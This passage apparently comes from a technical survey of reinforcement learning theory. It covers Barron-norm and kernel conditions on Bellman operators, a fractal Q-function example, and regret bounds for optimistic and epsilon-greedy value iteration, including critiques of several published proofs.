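Suppose a patient's first measurement x₁ lies between 0 and 1. The next state is drawn from a distribution over good states with probability 0.2 + 0.6x₁, and otherwise from a distribution over bad states that doesn't overlap with the first. If ρ is an equal mixture of the two distributions, the density of the next state relative to ρ is 0.4 + 1.2x₁ at good states and 1.6 − 1.2x₁ at bad states. With biases included, these functions have norms 1.6 and 2.8, so B_p = 2.8. If B_r = 1 and H = 20, every Q-function has norm at most 1 + 20 × 2.8 = 57. This bound is not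 tight, because even in the worst case, where V = 20 at bad states and 0 at good ones, the expected future value is 16 − 12x₁ and the Q-function has norm at most 29.

In this example, the next state carries little information about the current one. Precise transitions make B_p much larger. Suppose that, under one action, N states lead to N non-overlapping sets of next states. The distribution ρ gives probability at most 1/N to at least one of these sets, so the density must reach N somewhere on that set. A function's Barron norm is at least its largest value, so B_p ≥ N. In ten dimensions, if an action moves the learner to a random point in a cube of side 0.1 around its current position, N is about 10¹⁰. B_p goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero.

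### Linear MDPs and deterministic environments

For linear function classes, Long and Han characterise the smoothing condition exactly. Let φ(s, a) be a vector of k known features, and let the function space consist of all weighted sums of them. A linear MDP (Markov decision process) is an environment in which, at each step, the reward is such a sum and the transition probabilities have the form

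P(· | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(·) + … + φ_k(s, a) μ_k(·),

where the μᵢ are signed measures over next states. The theorem states that, on a compact set of states and actions, smoothing holds if and only if the environment is a linear MDP.

One direction follows by substitution, since E[f(s′)] is the sum of φᵢ(s, a) ∫ f dμᵢ, which is linear in the features. For the converse, setting f = 0 shows that the reward is linear in the features. E[f(s′)] depends linearly on f, and smoothing bounds its feature weights by a multiple of sup|f|. By the Riesz representation theorem, each weight is therefore the integral of f against a signed measure μᵢ for continuous f.

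This excludes nearly every deterministic environment. In such an environment, P(· | s, a) is a point mass. Point masses at different states are linearly independent, and k measures span at most k dimensions, so at most k states are reachable at any later step. A robot arm modeled with 50 features could reach at most 50 positions. Long and Han prove a similar equivalence for an RKHS, which implies that a deterministic environment can reach only countably many states. They leave the Barron space case open because the Barron norm has no formula in terms of eigenvalues, and they describe B_r and B_p as only a sufficient condition. They also note that little work has been done on concrete conditions for closure or the all-policies condition.

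According to a result quoted by Wojtowytsch, a smooth map of the state space with a smooth inverse must be affine (linear plus a constant) if composing every Barron function with it gives another Barron function. So if the dynamics are deterministic, smooth, invertible and not affine, a Bellman step takes some Barron function out of the Barron space. The motion of a pendulum over one time step is such a map. Affine dynamics keep the function in the space, but they can multiply its norm by the factor by which they stretch distances. A stretch of 1.1 per step can multiply the norm by about 14,000 over 100 steps.

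### Simple dynamics with a fractal value function

Under these results, Q⋆ could still be simple in most deterministic environments, even if some other functions leave the space. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a deterministic environment where Q⋆ is not simple. The state is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Action 0 moves the state to 2s, and action 1 moves it to 2s + 2^(−H), keeping only the fractional part in both cases. The reward is 1 if s ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for action 1. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, and H = 1/(1 − γ) acts as the episode length.

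In binary, doubling shifts the digits of s one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit. Action 1 also adds 1 to the H-th digit after the shift. For example, with H = 4 and s = 0.10110, action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The extra 1 becomes the first digit three steps later and earns a reward. The best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of s is 0, so it alternates between the two actions over 2^(H+1) intervals. For H = 20 that is about two million intervals, even though the dynamics of each action have at most three linear pieces.

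Dong and colleagues prove that the optimal value function and Q-function are fractals with no derivative anywhere, so their Barron norms are infinite. Close approximations also have large norms. By the paper's formula, changing only the H-th digit of the state s moves s by only 2^(−H) but changes the optimal value by γ^(H−1), which is more than 0.36. A function within 0.1 of the optimal value at every state must therefore have a slope of at least 0.16 × 2^H somewhere, and its Barron norm is at least as large. For H = 20, that is about 170,000. Requiring only a small mean-square error doesn't reduce the norm much, because a function with a far smaller slope takes nearly the same value at both states of such a pair and so has a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.18.

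Dong and colleagues also show that small networks cannot produce a high-reward policy, even if their values are allowed to be inaccurate. Any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward has a number of pieces exponential in H, and so does any piecewise linear Q-function that leads to such a policy. A two-layer ReLU network with m neurons has at most m + 1 pieces on a line, so m must be exponential in H. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so the result does not exclude networks whose depth grows with H.

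The example depends on noiseless dynamics that double every small difference. If random noise gives the next state a density with finite B_p, and the reward also has a finite norm, the bound B_r + H·B_p applies however strongly the dynamics stretch distances. However, Dong and colleagues also generated piecewise linear dynamics at random and often found Q-functions much more complex than the dynamics, so such complexity is not limited to this example.

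Q⋆ can also have a small norm when B_p is huge. This can happen if some coordinates of the state move in a complicated way but never affect the reward, because the dynamics are then hard to represent but the Q-function is simple.

When the dynamics are simpler than the Q-function, Dong and colleagues suggest learning the dynamics and planning with them. A learner that uses the learned dynamics to look k steps ahead, and then applies its Q-function, can follow a policy with about 2^k times as many pieces as the Q-function. In their experiments, adding such a planner at test time improved existing algorithms on simulated robot control tasks.

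## What regret does optimism achieve in reinforcement learning with kernel and wide-network value functions?

If a Bellman step maps every bounded function into a fixed ball of an RKHS whose kernel eigenvalues decay exponentially, an optimistic learner can achieve regret of order H²√T, up to logarithmic factors. The same analysis gives no useful bound for the ReLU NTK, whose eigenvalues decay slowly. Later algorithms do better, and a theorem from October 2026 determines the best possible exponent of T for a family of kernels that includes the ReLU NTK. For the ReLU NTK, this exponent depends only on the number of action coordinates, not on the number of state coordinates.

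### Value iteration with a bonus

In *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2020) analyse optimistic least-squares value iteration. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from the last step, with the value after that step set to zero. At step h, it does the following:

1. For every past episode, it adds the reward at step h to its current estimate Vₕ₊₁ of the value of the next state. These sums are the regression targets.
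2. It fits a function Q̂ₕ of state and action to the targets by kernel ridge regression.
3. It adds a bonus β·q(s, a), where q is the same uncertainty as in NeuralUCB, computed from the state-action pairs visited at step h. It then cuts the result off at 0 and at H − h + 1, the most reward that can remain. This gives Qₕ.
4. It sets Vₕ(s) to the maximum of Qₕ(s, a) over actions.

During the episode the learner takes the action with the highest Qₕ at each step.

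Working backwards carries the bonus to earlier steps. Suppose that, with the patient who comes twice, the learner has prescribed the slow remedy several times but has never tried the treatment that earns 1 at the second visit. With a large enough β, the bonus of that treatment raises the value of the second visit to its cap of 1. The first-visit targets for the slow remedy are then close to 1, so the learner prescribes it again and gets a chance to try the treatment. A bonus for the first visit alone would fade, because the learner already knows that the slow remedy earns nothing immediately.

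### From a valid bonus to a sum of bonuses

We call the bonus valid if Q̂ₕ is within β·q of T*Qₕ₊₁ at every state-action pair and every step, where T*Qₕ₊₁ is the exact Bellman update applied to the learner's estimate for the next step.

With a valid bonus, Qₕ is never below Q⋆ₕ, which follows by backward induction. After the last step both are zero. If Qₕ₊₁ ≥ Q⋆ₕ₊₁ everywhere, then T*Qₕ₊₁ ≥ T*Q⋆ₕ₊₁ = Q⋆ₕ because a Bellman step preserves order, and the bonus ensures that Qₕ is at least T*Qₕ₊₁. The regret of an episode is therefore at most V₁(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁), the difference between the learner's estimate and the true value of its policy π.

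This difference unrolls along the policy's own path. At the pair (sₕ, aₕ) that the learner visits,

Vₕ(sₕ) ≤ rₕ + E[Vₕ₊₁(s′)] + 2βq(sₕ, aₕ),  Vₕ^π(sₕ) = rₕ + E[Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)].

Subtracting shows that the gap at step h is at most 2βq(sₕ, aₕ) plus the expected gap at step h + 1. So the regret of the episode is at most

2β · E[ q(s₁, a₁) + … + q(s_H, a_H) ].

The determinant argument for NeuralUCB applies separately to each step of an episode and bounds that step's uncertainties, summed over T episodes, by 2√(γ_T T). The resulting bound on total regret is 4βH√(γ_T T), apart from random fluctuations, and Yang and colleagues prove a bound of 5βH√(γ_T T) with high probability. The regret bound sums uncertainty only over the states and actions the learner visits, but the bonus has to be valid for every state and action, and this requirement determines β.

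### Why value functions need a cover

In a bandit problem, the regression estimates one fixed reward function, and the noise averages out. In reinforcement learning, the regression targets contain Vₕ₊₁(s′), and the learner computed Vₕ₊₁ from the same data.

Suppose the next state is uniform on [0,1] whatever the learner does, and the learner has seen 100 transitions. For any function V with values between 0 and 1 that is fixed in advance, the average of V over the 100 observed states is within 0.2 of its expectation with probability above 99.9%. This bound can fail when V depends on the data. For example, if V equals 1 within 0.00005 of each observed state and 0 elsewhere, its average over the observed states is 1, but its expectation is at most 0.01.

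Kernel ridge regression does not normally produce such a function, but the proof has to exclude it. Yang and colleagues do so with a union bound over every value function that the algorithm could produce. They approximate this class to within H/T at every input by N functions, which adds log N to the square of the confidence width. The regret is then at most of order

H² √T · √( d_eff (d_eff + log N) ),

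where d_eff is the information gain γ_T. One factor H comes from the H steps and the other from the size of the values. If H = 1 there is no next state, so log N disappears and the bound becomes γ_T√T, as for GP-UCB.

With a finite number of linear features, log N grows only logarithmically with T. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) point out in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that it grows as a power of T for kernels such as the ReLU NTK.

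Part of the argument can avoid the cover if the estimator is an average. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates the expected next value by taking a weighted average over past transitions. Averaging preserves order, so its proof of optimism needs a confidence interval only for V⋆, which is fixed. This argument fails for kernel ridge regression, which can put negative weights on past observations. Even with averages, bounding the regret from above still requires controlling the estimated value function.

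### Where the norm enters

Yang and colleagues assume that T* maps every function with values between 0 and H into the RKHS ball of some radius B. This is a form of the smoothing condition from the previous section. Their theorem requires

β² ≥ H² (8γ_T + 8 log N + 16 log(2TH) + 22) + 2B².

The last term accounts for the bias from the ridge penalty, which shrinks the estimate towards zero, as in NeuralUCB. It adds at most √2·B to β, which adds a term of order BH√(γ_T T) to the regret. With the earlier bound B = B_r + H·B_p, that term is of order H²B_p√(γ_T T) for long episodes.

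The norm also has an indirect effect, because N depends on β. The functions in the cover include the bonus, so a larger β gives a larger class, which in turn requires a larger β. The condition on β may therefore have no solution.

### Which kernels give sublinear regret?

For a kernel of finite rank k, the bound is of order H²√(k³T), up to logarithmic factors. For example, if only the input weights of a network with activation z² are trained, its NTK is proportional to (x·x′)², which has rank d(d+1)/2, or 55 in ten dimensions. But this network can represent only quadratic functions.

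The squared-exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) is much richer. It is the random-feature kernel of a network with cosine activations, normally distributed input weights and uniformly distributed phases. For this kernel, Yang and colleagues obtain regret of order H²(log T)^(1+1.5d)√T. The bound is sublinear in T for every dimension d, but for d = 10 the logarithm is raised to the power 16. Ignoring constants and H, the bound then falls below T only after about 10⁷¹ episodes.

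If the j-th eigenvalue is of order j^(−b), the condition on β becomes the obstacle. Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2023), in *Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds*, bound the bonus part of log N by (βT/H)^(4/(b−1)), up to logarithms. Inserting this into the condition gives

(β/H)² ≥ (βT/H)^(4/(b−1)).

For b ≤ 3, the right side grows at least as fast in β as the left, and no admissible β satisfies the inequality. For b > 3, β must be at least of order H·T^(2/(b−3)), which matches an exponent in Yang and colleagues' result for polynomial decay. The ReLU NTK has b = d/(d−1), which is at most 2 for d ≥ 2, so this argument yields no valid bonus in any of those dimensions.

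Smoother activations help only if they are extremely smooth. Vakili and Olkhovskaya note that the bound for polynomial decay can be sublinear only if b > d + 2. For the activation max(0, z)^s, the earlier formula for b makes this condition s > d²/2, so s must be at least 51 in ten dimensions, whereas s = 6 was enough for the bandit bound γ_T√T.

In *Local Linearity*, Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024) credit Yang and colleagues with a better exponent, (ν + 3d/2)/(2ν + d), for Matérn kernels of smoothness ν. This is the exponent of γ_T√T, with no contribution from log N. Even with this exponent, the bound is vacuous for ReLU, which corresponds to ν = 1/2.

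### The width of the network

Yang and colleagues also replace kernel ridge regression by a trained two-layer network of 2m neurons and compute the bonus from its gradients. The output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1. The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the initial function is zero. The regret bound is the kernel bound for the NTK plus an error term

poly(T, H) · m^(−1/12).

Halving this term takes 4,096 times as many neurons. In their 2022 paper on ε-greedy exploration, Liu, Viano and Cevher require a width of order T¹³. At that width, m^(−1/12) is about T^(−1.08), which cancels just over one power of T. A thousand episodes would need about 10³⁹ neurons, ignoring constants. The bound for the ReLU version is also vacuous, because the kernel's bound is.

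### Attempts to shrink the cover

Chowdhury and Oliveira avoid the need for a cover by assuming that every value function the algorithm could produce has a bounded RKHS norm, an assumption known as optimistic closure. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same kind of assumption for a learner that never restarts, and obtains regret of order T^((3ν+4d)/(4ν+4d)) for Matérn kernels. Vakili (2024), in *Open Problem*, calls the assumption unrealistic.

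Vakili and Olkhovskaya had tried to make the cover small instead. Their algorithm divides the state-action space into cubes, splits a cube once it has enough visits, and runs a separate regression in each. This keeps the information gain within each cube logarithmic in T. They stated a regret bound of order H²T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), the optimal rate for bandits with the same kernel.

Maran and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof covers the value functions only as restricted to one cube, but a transition that starts in the cube can end anywhere, and the regression target uses the value there. They add that the same shortcut would trivially prove the optimal rate for finite state spaces, where researchers already know the shortcut is invalid. Pavlovic and colleagues, including Vakili, accept that the stated bound does not follow. Vakili had by then reopened the question in *Open Problem*,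 asking whether sublinear regret is possible under these assumptions and what the best rate is.

Maran and colleagues answered the first part. They cut the space into N ≈ r^(−d) cells of side r and fit a polynomial in each. Learning all the polynomials costs about N√T in regret. A function of smoothness ν differs from its local polynomial by about r^ν, which adds r^ν·T. Balancing the two terms gives

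T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)),

which is sublinear for every ν > 0. Their algorithm, CINDERELLA, chooses the optimistic estimates for all steps jointly, by an optimisation for which nobody has an efficient method.

This result needs a Bellman step that turns any bounded function into a smooth one. Maran and colleagues had shown earlier that regret of order 2^H · T^((d+1)/(d+2)) is unavoidable if rewards and transitions are only Lipschitz. The exponential factor is consistent with the doubling example in the previous section.

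### The rate that now stands

Maran and colleagues saw two candidates for the optimal exponent, their own and the bandit exponent (ν+d)/(2ν+d). Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that both are too large. They study kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space, which include the Matérn kernels, with d_S state coordinates and d_A action coordinates. Up to logarithms, the best achievable regret is of order T^max(e_A, e_B), where

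e_A = (ν + d_A)/(2ν + d_A),  e_B = (ν + d_A + 3d_S/2)/(2ν + d_A + 2d_S).

Errors over states and errors over actions affect regret differently because the learner chooses only the actions. If transition densities have RKHS norm at most B_p and k(z, z) ≤ 1, then under any policy, the probability of being in a set of states of volume v at any given step after the first is at most B_p·v. A large error confined to a small set of states therefore adds little regret, but an error confined to a small region of the action space can add regret in every episode, because that region may contain the best action each time.

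A calculation with hidden bumps, like the one for the sphere, reproduces both exponents. At a single state, a bump of radius θ and bounded norm has height h of order θ^ν, and it can be in any of θ^(−d_A) places. Finding it takes about θ^(−d_A)/h² episodes. Setting this equal to T gives regret hT of order T^e_A. The environment can also have one hidden bump in each of θ^(−d_S) groups of states. The norm bound then applies to all the bumps together, so their height falls to θ^(ν+d_S/2), but each group receives only Tθ^(d_S) episodes. Setting the number of episodes needed to find a bump equal to the number its group receives gives regret of order T^e_B. The first kind of environment is harder if d_A > 2ν, and the second is harder if d_A < 2ν.

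Both exponents reduce to the bandit exponent when d_S = 0, as Hu and Simchi-Levi note. Setting d_A = 0 in e_B gives (2ν+3d_S)/(4ν+4d_S). For the ReLU NTK, this equals the exponent found earlier for kernel regression with SquareCB and a few actions.

The table compares the exponents of T when the state and action together have nine coordinates. It uses the equivalence between the NTK and Matérn kernels, with ν = 1/2 for ReLU and ν = 5/2 for the activation max(0, z)³. Applying the theorem to the NTK this way combines two published results and assumes that the inputs fill a patch of the sphere.

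| Activation | d_S, d_A | γ_T√T, no covering term | Maran and colleagues | Stated in 2023, proof incomplete | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 8, 1 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| ReLU | 6, 3 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| max(0, z)³ | 8, 1 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| max(0, z)³ | 6, 3 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

For ReLU, e_A is at least as large as e_B, so the optimal rate is T^((2d_A+1)/(2d_A+2)) for any number of state coordinates. Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.1 with one action coordinate takes about 10⁴ episodes, compared with about 10³⁸ under the bound of Maran and colleagues. Hu and Simchi-Levi show that the constants grow at most polynomially in H, in the number of coordinates, and in the norm bounds B_r and B_p, but the constants still matter because B_p can be enormous when transitions are precise.

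Their algorithm, SOVI, starts with all Q-functions in a norm ball and discards those whose predictions disagree too much with the observed rewards and next states. It adds no bonus. It chooses the first action by a separate procedure, because an adversary may pick the starting state and the density bound does not apply there. The pseudocode tests every function in an infinite class, so the algorithm shows what is statistically achievable but is not a practical method.

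Pavlovic and colleagues have a method that runs in time polynomial in the number of episodes and needs even less information. In each round the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and sees only which trajectory a judge prefers. Strong regularisation keeps the norm of the estimated reward small, which also keeps the covering number small. For Matérn kernels the regret is sublinear for every ν, but the exponent is 0.997 when ν = 1/2 and there are nine coordinates.

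## What regret does random exploration achieve when value functions have bounded Barron norm?

Optimistic value iteration needs a bonus that is valid at every state and action. For a Barron ball in high dimension, such a bonus stays large until the learner has an enormous amount of data. A learner that explores by taking random actions needs no bonus. If Bellman steps keep value functions in a Barron ball, its regret can grow like T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)) in any dimension, where K, which lies between 1 and H, is the number of consecutive random steps that exploration may need. The exponent is 5/6 for K = 1 and 23/24 for K = 10. The second bound is still sublinear, but it becomes useful only after a very large number of episodes.

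### Value iteration without a bonus

In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues analyse an algorithm modelled on the deep Q-network (DQN), an early success of deep reinforcement learning on Atari video games. In episode t, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a batch of past episodes from memory, a fixed fraction of t. This is called experience replay.
2. It runs the backward regression of optimistic value iteration without the bonus. In place of kernel ridge regression, it fits a two-layer network Qₕ by exact least squares. The network has width m, path norm at most B and values between 0 and H.
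3. It plays the episode. At each step it takes one of the A actions uniformly at random with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest Qₕ.

DQN takes single gradient steps where this algorithm solves a full regression.

The main assumption is that T* maps every function with values between 0 and H into a Barron ball of some radius R. This is a form of the smoothing condition, and it excludes almost all deterministic environments. Suppose an action leads from two nearby states to two different next states. Some bounded function equals H at one of these next states and 0 at the other, so its Bellman update differs by at least H − 1 between the two nearby states. If those states are close enough, a function of Barron norm R cannot differ that much between them. So on a connected state space with H > 1, an action with deterministic transitions must lead to the same next state from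 every state.

### From regression error to regret

Write Γₕ = T*Qₕ₊₁ − Qₕ for the Bellman error at step h, also called the temporal-difference error. With a valid bonus, the learner's estimate is never below the true optimal value. Without one it can be too low, so the proof has to follow two paths. Unrolling V⋆₁ − V₁ along the optimal policy π⋆, and V₁ − V₁^π along the learner's greedy policy π, gives

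V⋆₁(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁) ≤ Σₕ E_π⋆|Γₕ| + Σₕ E_π|Γₕ|.

The next step bounds the mean square of Γₕ over the data. For any network f, the expected squared loss at step h is

E[(f(s, a) − rₕ − Vₕ₊₁(s′))²] = E[(f(s, a) − T*Qₕ₊₁(s, a))²] + E[Var(Vₕ₊₁(s′))].

Because the variance term does not depend on f, the mean square of Γₕ is the excess loss of the fitted network over the best network in the class, plus the latter's squared approximation error.

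The approximation error is at most 3R²/m, by the theorem of E and colleagues. Their approximating network can have path norm 2R, so B should be at least that large. The excess loss is at most twice the largest gap between sample loss and expected loss in the class, which the Rademacher complexity controls. Since the loss has slope of order H, n independent transitions give

mean square of Γₕ ≲ HB√(log d / n) + R²/m,

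up to a confidence term that is no larger in order.

### Errors on the data and errors along a path

This bound limits the average error over the replayed data, but the regret depends on the errors along the paths of π⋆ and π. Long and Han call this problem distribution mismatch. Suppose Qₕ is 0.5 too high in states that make up one ten-thousandth of the data, and exact elsewhere. The root-mean-square error is only 0.005, but the overestimate may lead the greedy policy into those states in every episode, losing 0.5 each time.

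Liu and colleagues try to close the gap by bounding the largest error at any state and action. They argue that because ε-greedy exploration visits every state-action pair, the pairs where |Γₕ| is close to its maximum have probability at least of order (ε/A)^H in the data. They do not account for how likely each state is. With H = 1 and a starting state drawn uniformly from N possibilities, a pair with a non-greedy action has probability ε/(AN), which can be far below ε/A. In a continuous state space, this probability is usually zero. The lemma would also imply that the largest error shrinks like n^(−1/4) in every dimension for fixed ε and A, which contradicts the lower bounds on uniform error for the Barron ball.

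The conclusion can be saved, because regret requires only the average error along the two paths. An ε-greedy policy takes each action with probability at least ε/A. Any path of h steps therefore has at least (ε/A)^h times the probability it has under another policy, since the transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel. If all episodes start from the same distribution, then for every policy π,

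E_π|Γₕ| ≤ √(E_π Γₕ²) ≤ (A/ε)^(h/2) √(E_data Γₕ²).

This argument gives the factor that Liu and colleagues use, with K = H, and works for infinitely many states, but it is not in their paper.

They allow K to be smaller than H, an idea they credit to Dann and colleagues. They associate K = H with sparse rewards and a small K with dense rewards that guide the learner. In the corrected argument, (A/ε)^K must bound, up to a constant, how much more likely a state-action pair can be under π⋆ or π than in the data.

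Random transitions can also make K small. In the earlier example with a patient's measurement, the density of the next state lies between 0.4 and 1.6 for every current state. If this holds for every action, any two policies reach a given set of states with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most 4. The algorithm then needs to explore only the current action, and K = 1 however long the episode is.

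### How much should the learner explore?

Summing over steps and episodes gives the theorem of Liu and colleagues before they choose ε. Leaving out the confidence level and the replay fraction, it is

Regret ≲ (A/ε)^(K/2) · [H²B(log d)^(1/4) T^(3/4) + H²T/√m] + εHT + √(H³T).

The second term in the brackets is no larger than the first once m reaches √T, or a thousand neurons for a million episodes. The term εHT is the regret from the random actions, and √(H³T) comes from chance fluctuations.

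Raising ε lowers the first part of the bound and raises the cost of exploration. Ignoring log d, the two are equal when

ε^((K+2)/2) = A^(K/2) · HB · T^(−1/4).

Solving for ε and inserting it into εHT gives

Regret ≲ A^(K/(K+2)) · B^(2/(K+2)) · H^((K+4)/(K+2)) · T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)).

The paper's final statement omits the factors containing A and B. For K = 1, the exponent of T is 5/6, the same as for ε-greedy in a contextual bandit whose regression regret is of order √T.

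The table shows the number of episodes needed for an average regret of 0.1 with two actions. It leaves out H, B and all constants.

| K | Exponent of T | Episodes to average regret 0.1, A = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | 4 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 7/8 ≈ 0.88 | about 2 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 13/14 ≈ 0.93 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 23/24 ≈ 0.96 | about 10³⁰ |

Liu and colleagues remark that a regret bound can avoid exponential dependence on H if it has a worse exponent of T. This is true of the regret formula, where the factor containing A is always less than A. But reaching an average regret of η takes A^(2K)/η^(2K+4) episodes, which is still exponential in K.

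### The norm and the episode length

The theorem has a larger power of B than its proof requires. In the appendix, B is inside the square root of the mean-square error, and the final simplification replaces √B by B. The theorem remains true for B ≥ 1, but keeping √B gives a sharper bound and, after balancing, lowers B^(2/(K+2)) to B^(1/(K+2)).

However, B must grow as episodes get longer. The main assumption applies to the constant function H, whose Bellman update is at least H everywhere. A function's Barron norm is at least its largest value, so R ≥ H, and the factor of 2 in the approximation theorem then requires B to be at least 2H. The earlier bound B_r + H·B_p shows that linear growth is enough when rewards and transition densities have bounded norms. It is therefore natural to write B = bH and treat b as the norm that describes the environment.

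The correct power of H in the theorem also depends on what B means. The proof multiplies the Rademacher bound by an extra factor R, which it takes to be of order H, although the complexity of the class already includes the full norm B. Without that factor, the main term before balancing is H^(3/2)√B T^(3/4), or H²√b T^(3/4) with b = B/H. So the theorem's H² is correct if its B stands for the norm divided by H.

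Liu and colleagues, however, underestimate the loss from exploration. They state that random actions reduce the return of an episode by at most εH. This holds if the learner decides once per episode whether to explore, but the proof needs the learner to decide at every step. Suppose one wrong action ends all further reward, nearly all actions are wrong, H = 20 and ε = 0.01. The greedy policy earns 20 and the ε-greedy policy about 18, so the loss is about 2, while εH is 0.2. In general the loss can be of order εH².

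With both corrections, balancing gives

Regret ≲ H² · A^(K/(K+2)) · b^(1/(K+2)) · T^((2K+3)/(2K+4)).

The exponent of T does not change. Doubling the norm bound b multiplies the number of episodes needed for a given average regret by 4, whatever K is. Doubling the episode length H multiplies it by 4,096 even for K = 1.

### Smoothness instead of a norm

Liu and colleagues prove a second theorem for deep networks, in which T* maps bounded functions into a ball of a Besov space. Functions in this space have α derivatives in an averaged sense that allows occasional spikes and jumps. The network has depth of order log T, width of order T^(d/(2α+d)) up to logarithms, and mostly zero weights. After balancing, the exponent of T simplifies to

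1 − 2α/((2α + d)(K + 2)).

For K = 1 and α = 2, this exponent is 0.90 in ten dimensions and 0.99 in a hundred, while the exponent for the Barron ball is 0.83 in both. The two theorems give the same exponent when α = d/2, which agrees with the rule of thumb that the approximation rate on a Barron ball would ordinarily require d/2 derivatives.

For very smooth functions, the Besov exponent falls to (K+1)/(K+2), below the Barron exponent. One reason is that the Besov proof uses local Rademacher complexity, which measures only the part of the class close to the best function. The Barron proof uses the complexity of the whole ball, so its bound on the mean-square error cannot fall below order n^(−1/2). Using the best batch rate for shallow ReLU classes, n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), would lower the Barron exponent to 1 − (d+3)/((2d+3)(K+2)). For K = 1 and d = 10, the exponent would fall from 0.83 to 0.81.

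The Besov proof also requires the data distribution to have a square-integrable density, because it measures approximation error under the uniform distribution. Very precise transitions can make that density, and therefore the constant in the bound, extremely large.

Liu and colleagues also draw advice on architecture from the theorem. They note that DQN used five layers and a width of 512, and that log 512 is about 6. This is weak support, because the theorem relates depth to the logarithm of the number of episodes only up to an unspecified constant, so almost any depth would be consistent with it.

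### Are replayed data independent?

The Rademacher bound assumes independent transitions, but each episode's policy depends on everything the learner saw earlier. Liu and colleagues use experience replay, which they say approximately breaks this dependence. Random draws from a fixed memory are independent, but they add no information to what the memory already holds. If it held a single transition, a thousand draws would give a thousand copies of that transition, and the bound for n = 1,000 would not apply.

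Sequential Rademacher complexity offers a better justification because it covers inputs chosen in response to earlier outcomes. For a Barron ball, it is larger than ordinary Rademacher complexity by a factor of only a power of log T. To use it, the learner should train on its whole history.

The targets also depend on the data, because the learner fitted Vₕ₊₁ on the same episodes. Yang and colleagues faced the same problem and had to cover all value functions their algorithm could produce, including the bonuses. Without a bonus, Vₕ₊₁ is the maximum of A functions from one Barron ball, and the complexity of such maxima is at most about A times that of the ball. The proof can therefore take the worst case over Vₕ₊₁ as well as over Qₕ, which adds a factor that depends on A but leaves the exponent of T unchanged up to logarithms. The paper includes neither this repair nor the previous one.

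The assumption of exact minimisation is harder to remove. Liu and colleagues show that the analysis still holds with a small optimisation error, such as a root-mean-square error of H/√t in episode t. Summed over steps and episodes, these errors add regret of order H²√T (Liu and colleagues write H² log T), multiplied by the exploration factor (A/ε)^(K/2). This is less than the main term, but the result does not provide a way to find solutions this accurate.

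### Sampling from a simulator

Long and colleagues separate the regression problem from exploration. Their learner has a simulator that accepts any state, action and step and returns a reward and a next state. Working backwards, the learner draws n fresh state-action pairs at each step h from a distribution νₕ chosen in advance and fits a network by least squares with a path-norm penalty. Because the samples are fresh, the data at step h are independent of Vₕ₊₁, so the proof does not need a replay assumption.

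The distribution νₕ has to cover the state-action pairs a policy might visit. The concentration coefficient κₕ measures this coverage using the ratio of a policy's state-action probabilities at step h to those of νₕ. It is the largest root mean square of this ratio under νₕ, over all policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error over the state-action pairs any policy visits at step h is at most κₕ times the root-mean-square error under νₕ. In the distribution mismatch example, a policy that always enters the rare states gives κₕ = 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which is exactly the loss.

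If the reward has norm at most B_r, the transition densities have norm at most B_p, and the network has width of order √(n/A), the fitted policy falls short of optimal by at most order

κ · H³ · A^(1/4) · n^(−1/4),

up to logarithms, where κ = H^(−2) Σₕ h·κₕ. The learner uses Hn samples in total. The dimension of the state does not appear, and Long and colleagues show that the exponent of n is nearly the best possible for regression in high dimension.

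They leave open whether the dependence on H can be improved, and it can be reduced by one factor of H. Their proof tracks the distance between Qₕ and Q⋆ₕ, so an error at step h counts again at each earlier step. With the two-path inequality above, each Bellman error counts only twice, once along π⋆ and once along the greedy policy. The error is then of order H²A^(1/4)n^(−1/4) times the average of the κₕ. If the accuracy and the κₕ stay fixed, doubling H multiplies the required n by 256 instead of 4,096.

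More of the difficulty lies in the coefficients than the formula suggests. If νₕ combines a uniformly random action with the reference distribution of the next state, the ratio of any policy's probability to that of νₕ is at most A²B_p. Long and colleagues use this maximum as their bound on κ. Since the ratio averages 1 under νₕ, its root mean square is at most the square root of its maximum, so A√B_p is enough to bound κ.

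The learner must also know the reference distribution. Long and colleagues suggest replacing it with the distribution of next states from uniformly random states, which the simulator can generate. Under an extra positivity condition on the transition densities, this increases the largest ratio by only about √d. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, κₕ is at least the square root of the number of state-action pairs that policies can reach at step h. That number can be as large as A^h.

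### Random episodes instead of random steps

A learner without a simulator can collect the data for this method by playing some episodes entirely at random. Any policy's path of h steps is at most A^h times as likely as under the uniformly random policy, so κₕ ≤ A^(h/2). Suppose the learner spends about n episodes on this for each step, fits the Q-functions, and follows the resulting policy for the rest of the run. Leaving out the norms and powers of H, its regret is at most of order

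n + T · A^(H/2 + 1/4) · n^(−1/4).

The two terms balance at n = A^((2H+1)/5) · T^(4/5), so the regret is of order

A^((2H+1)/5) · T^(4/5).

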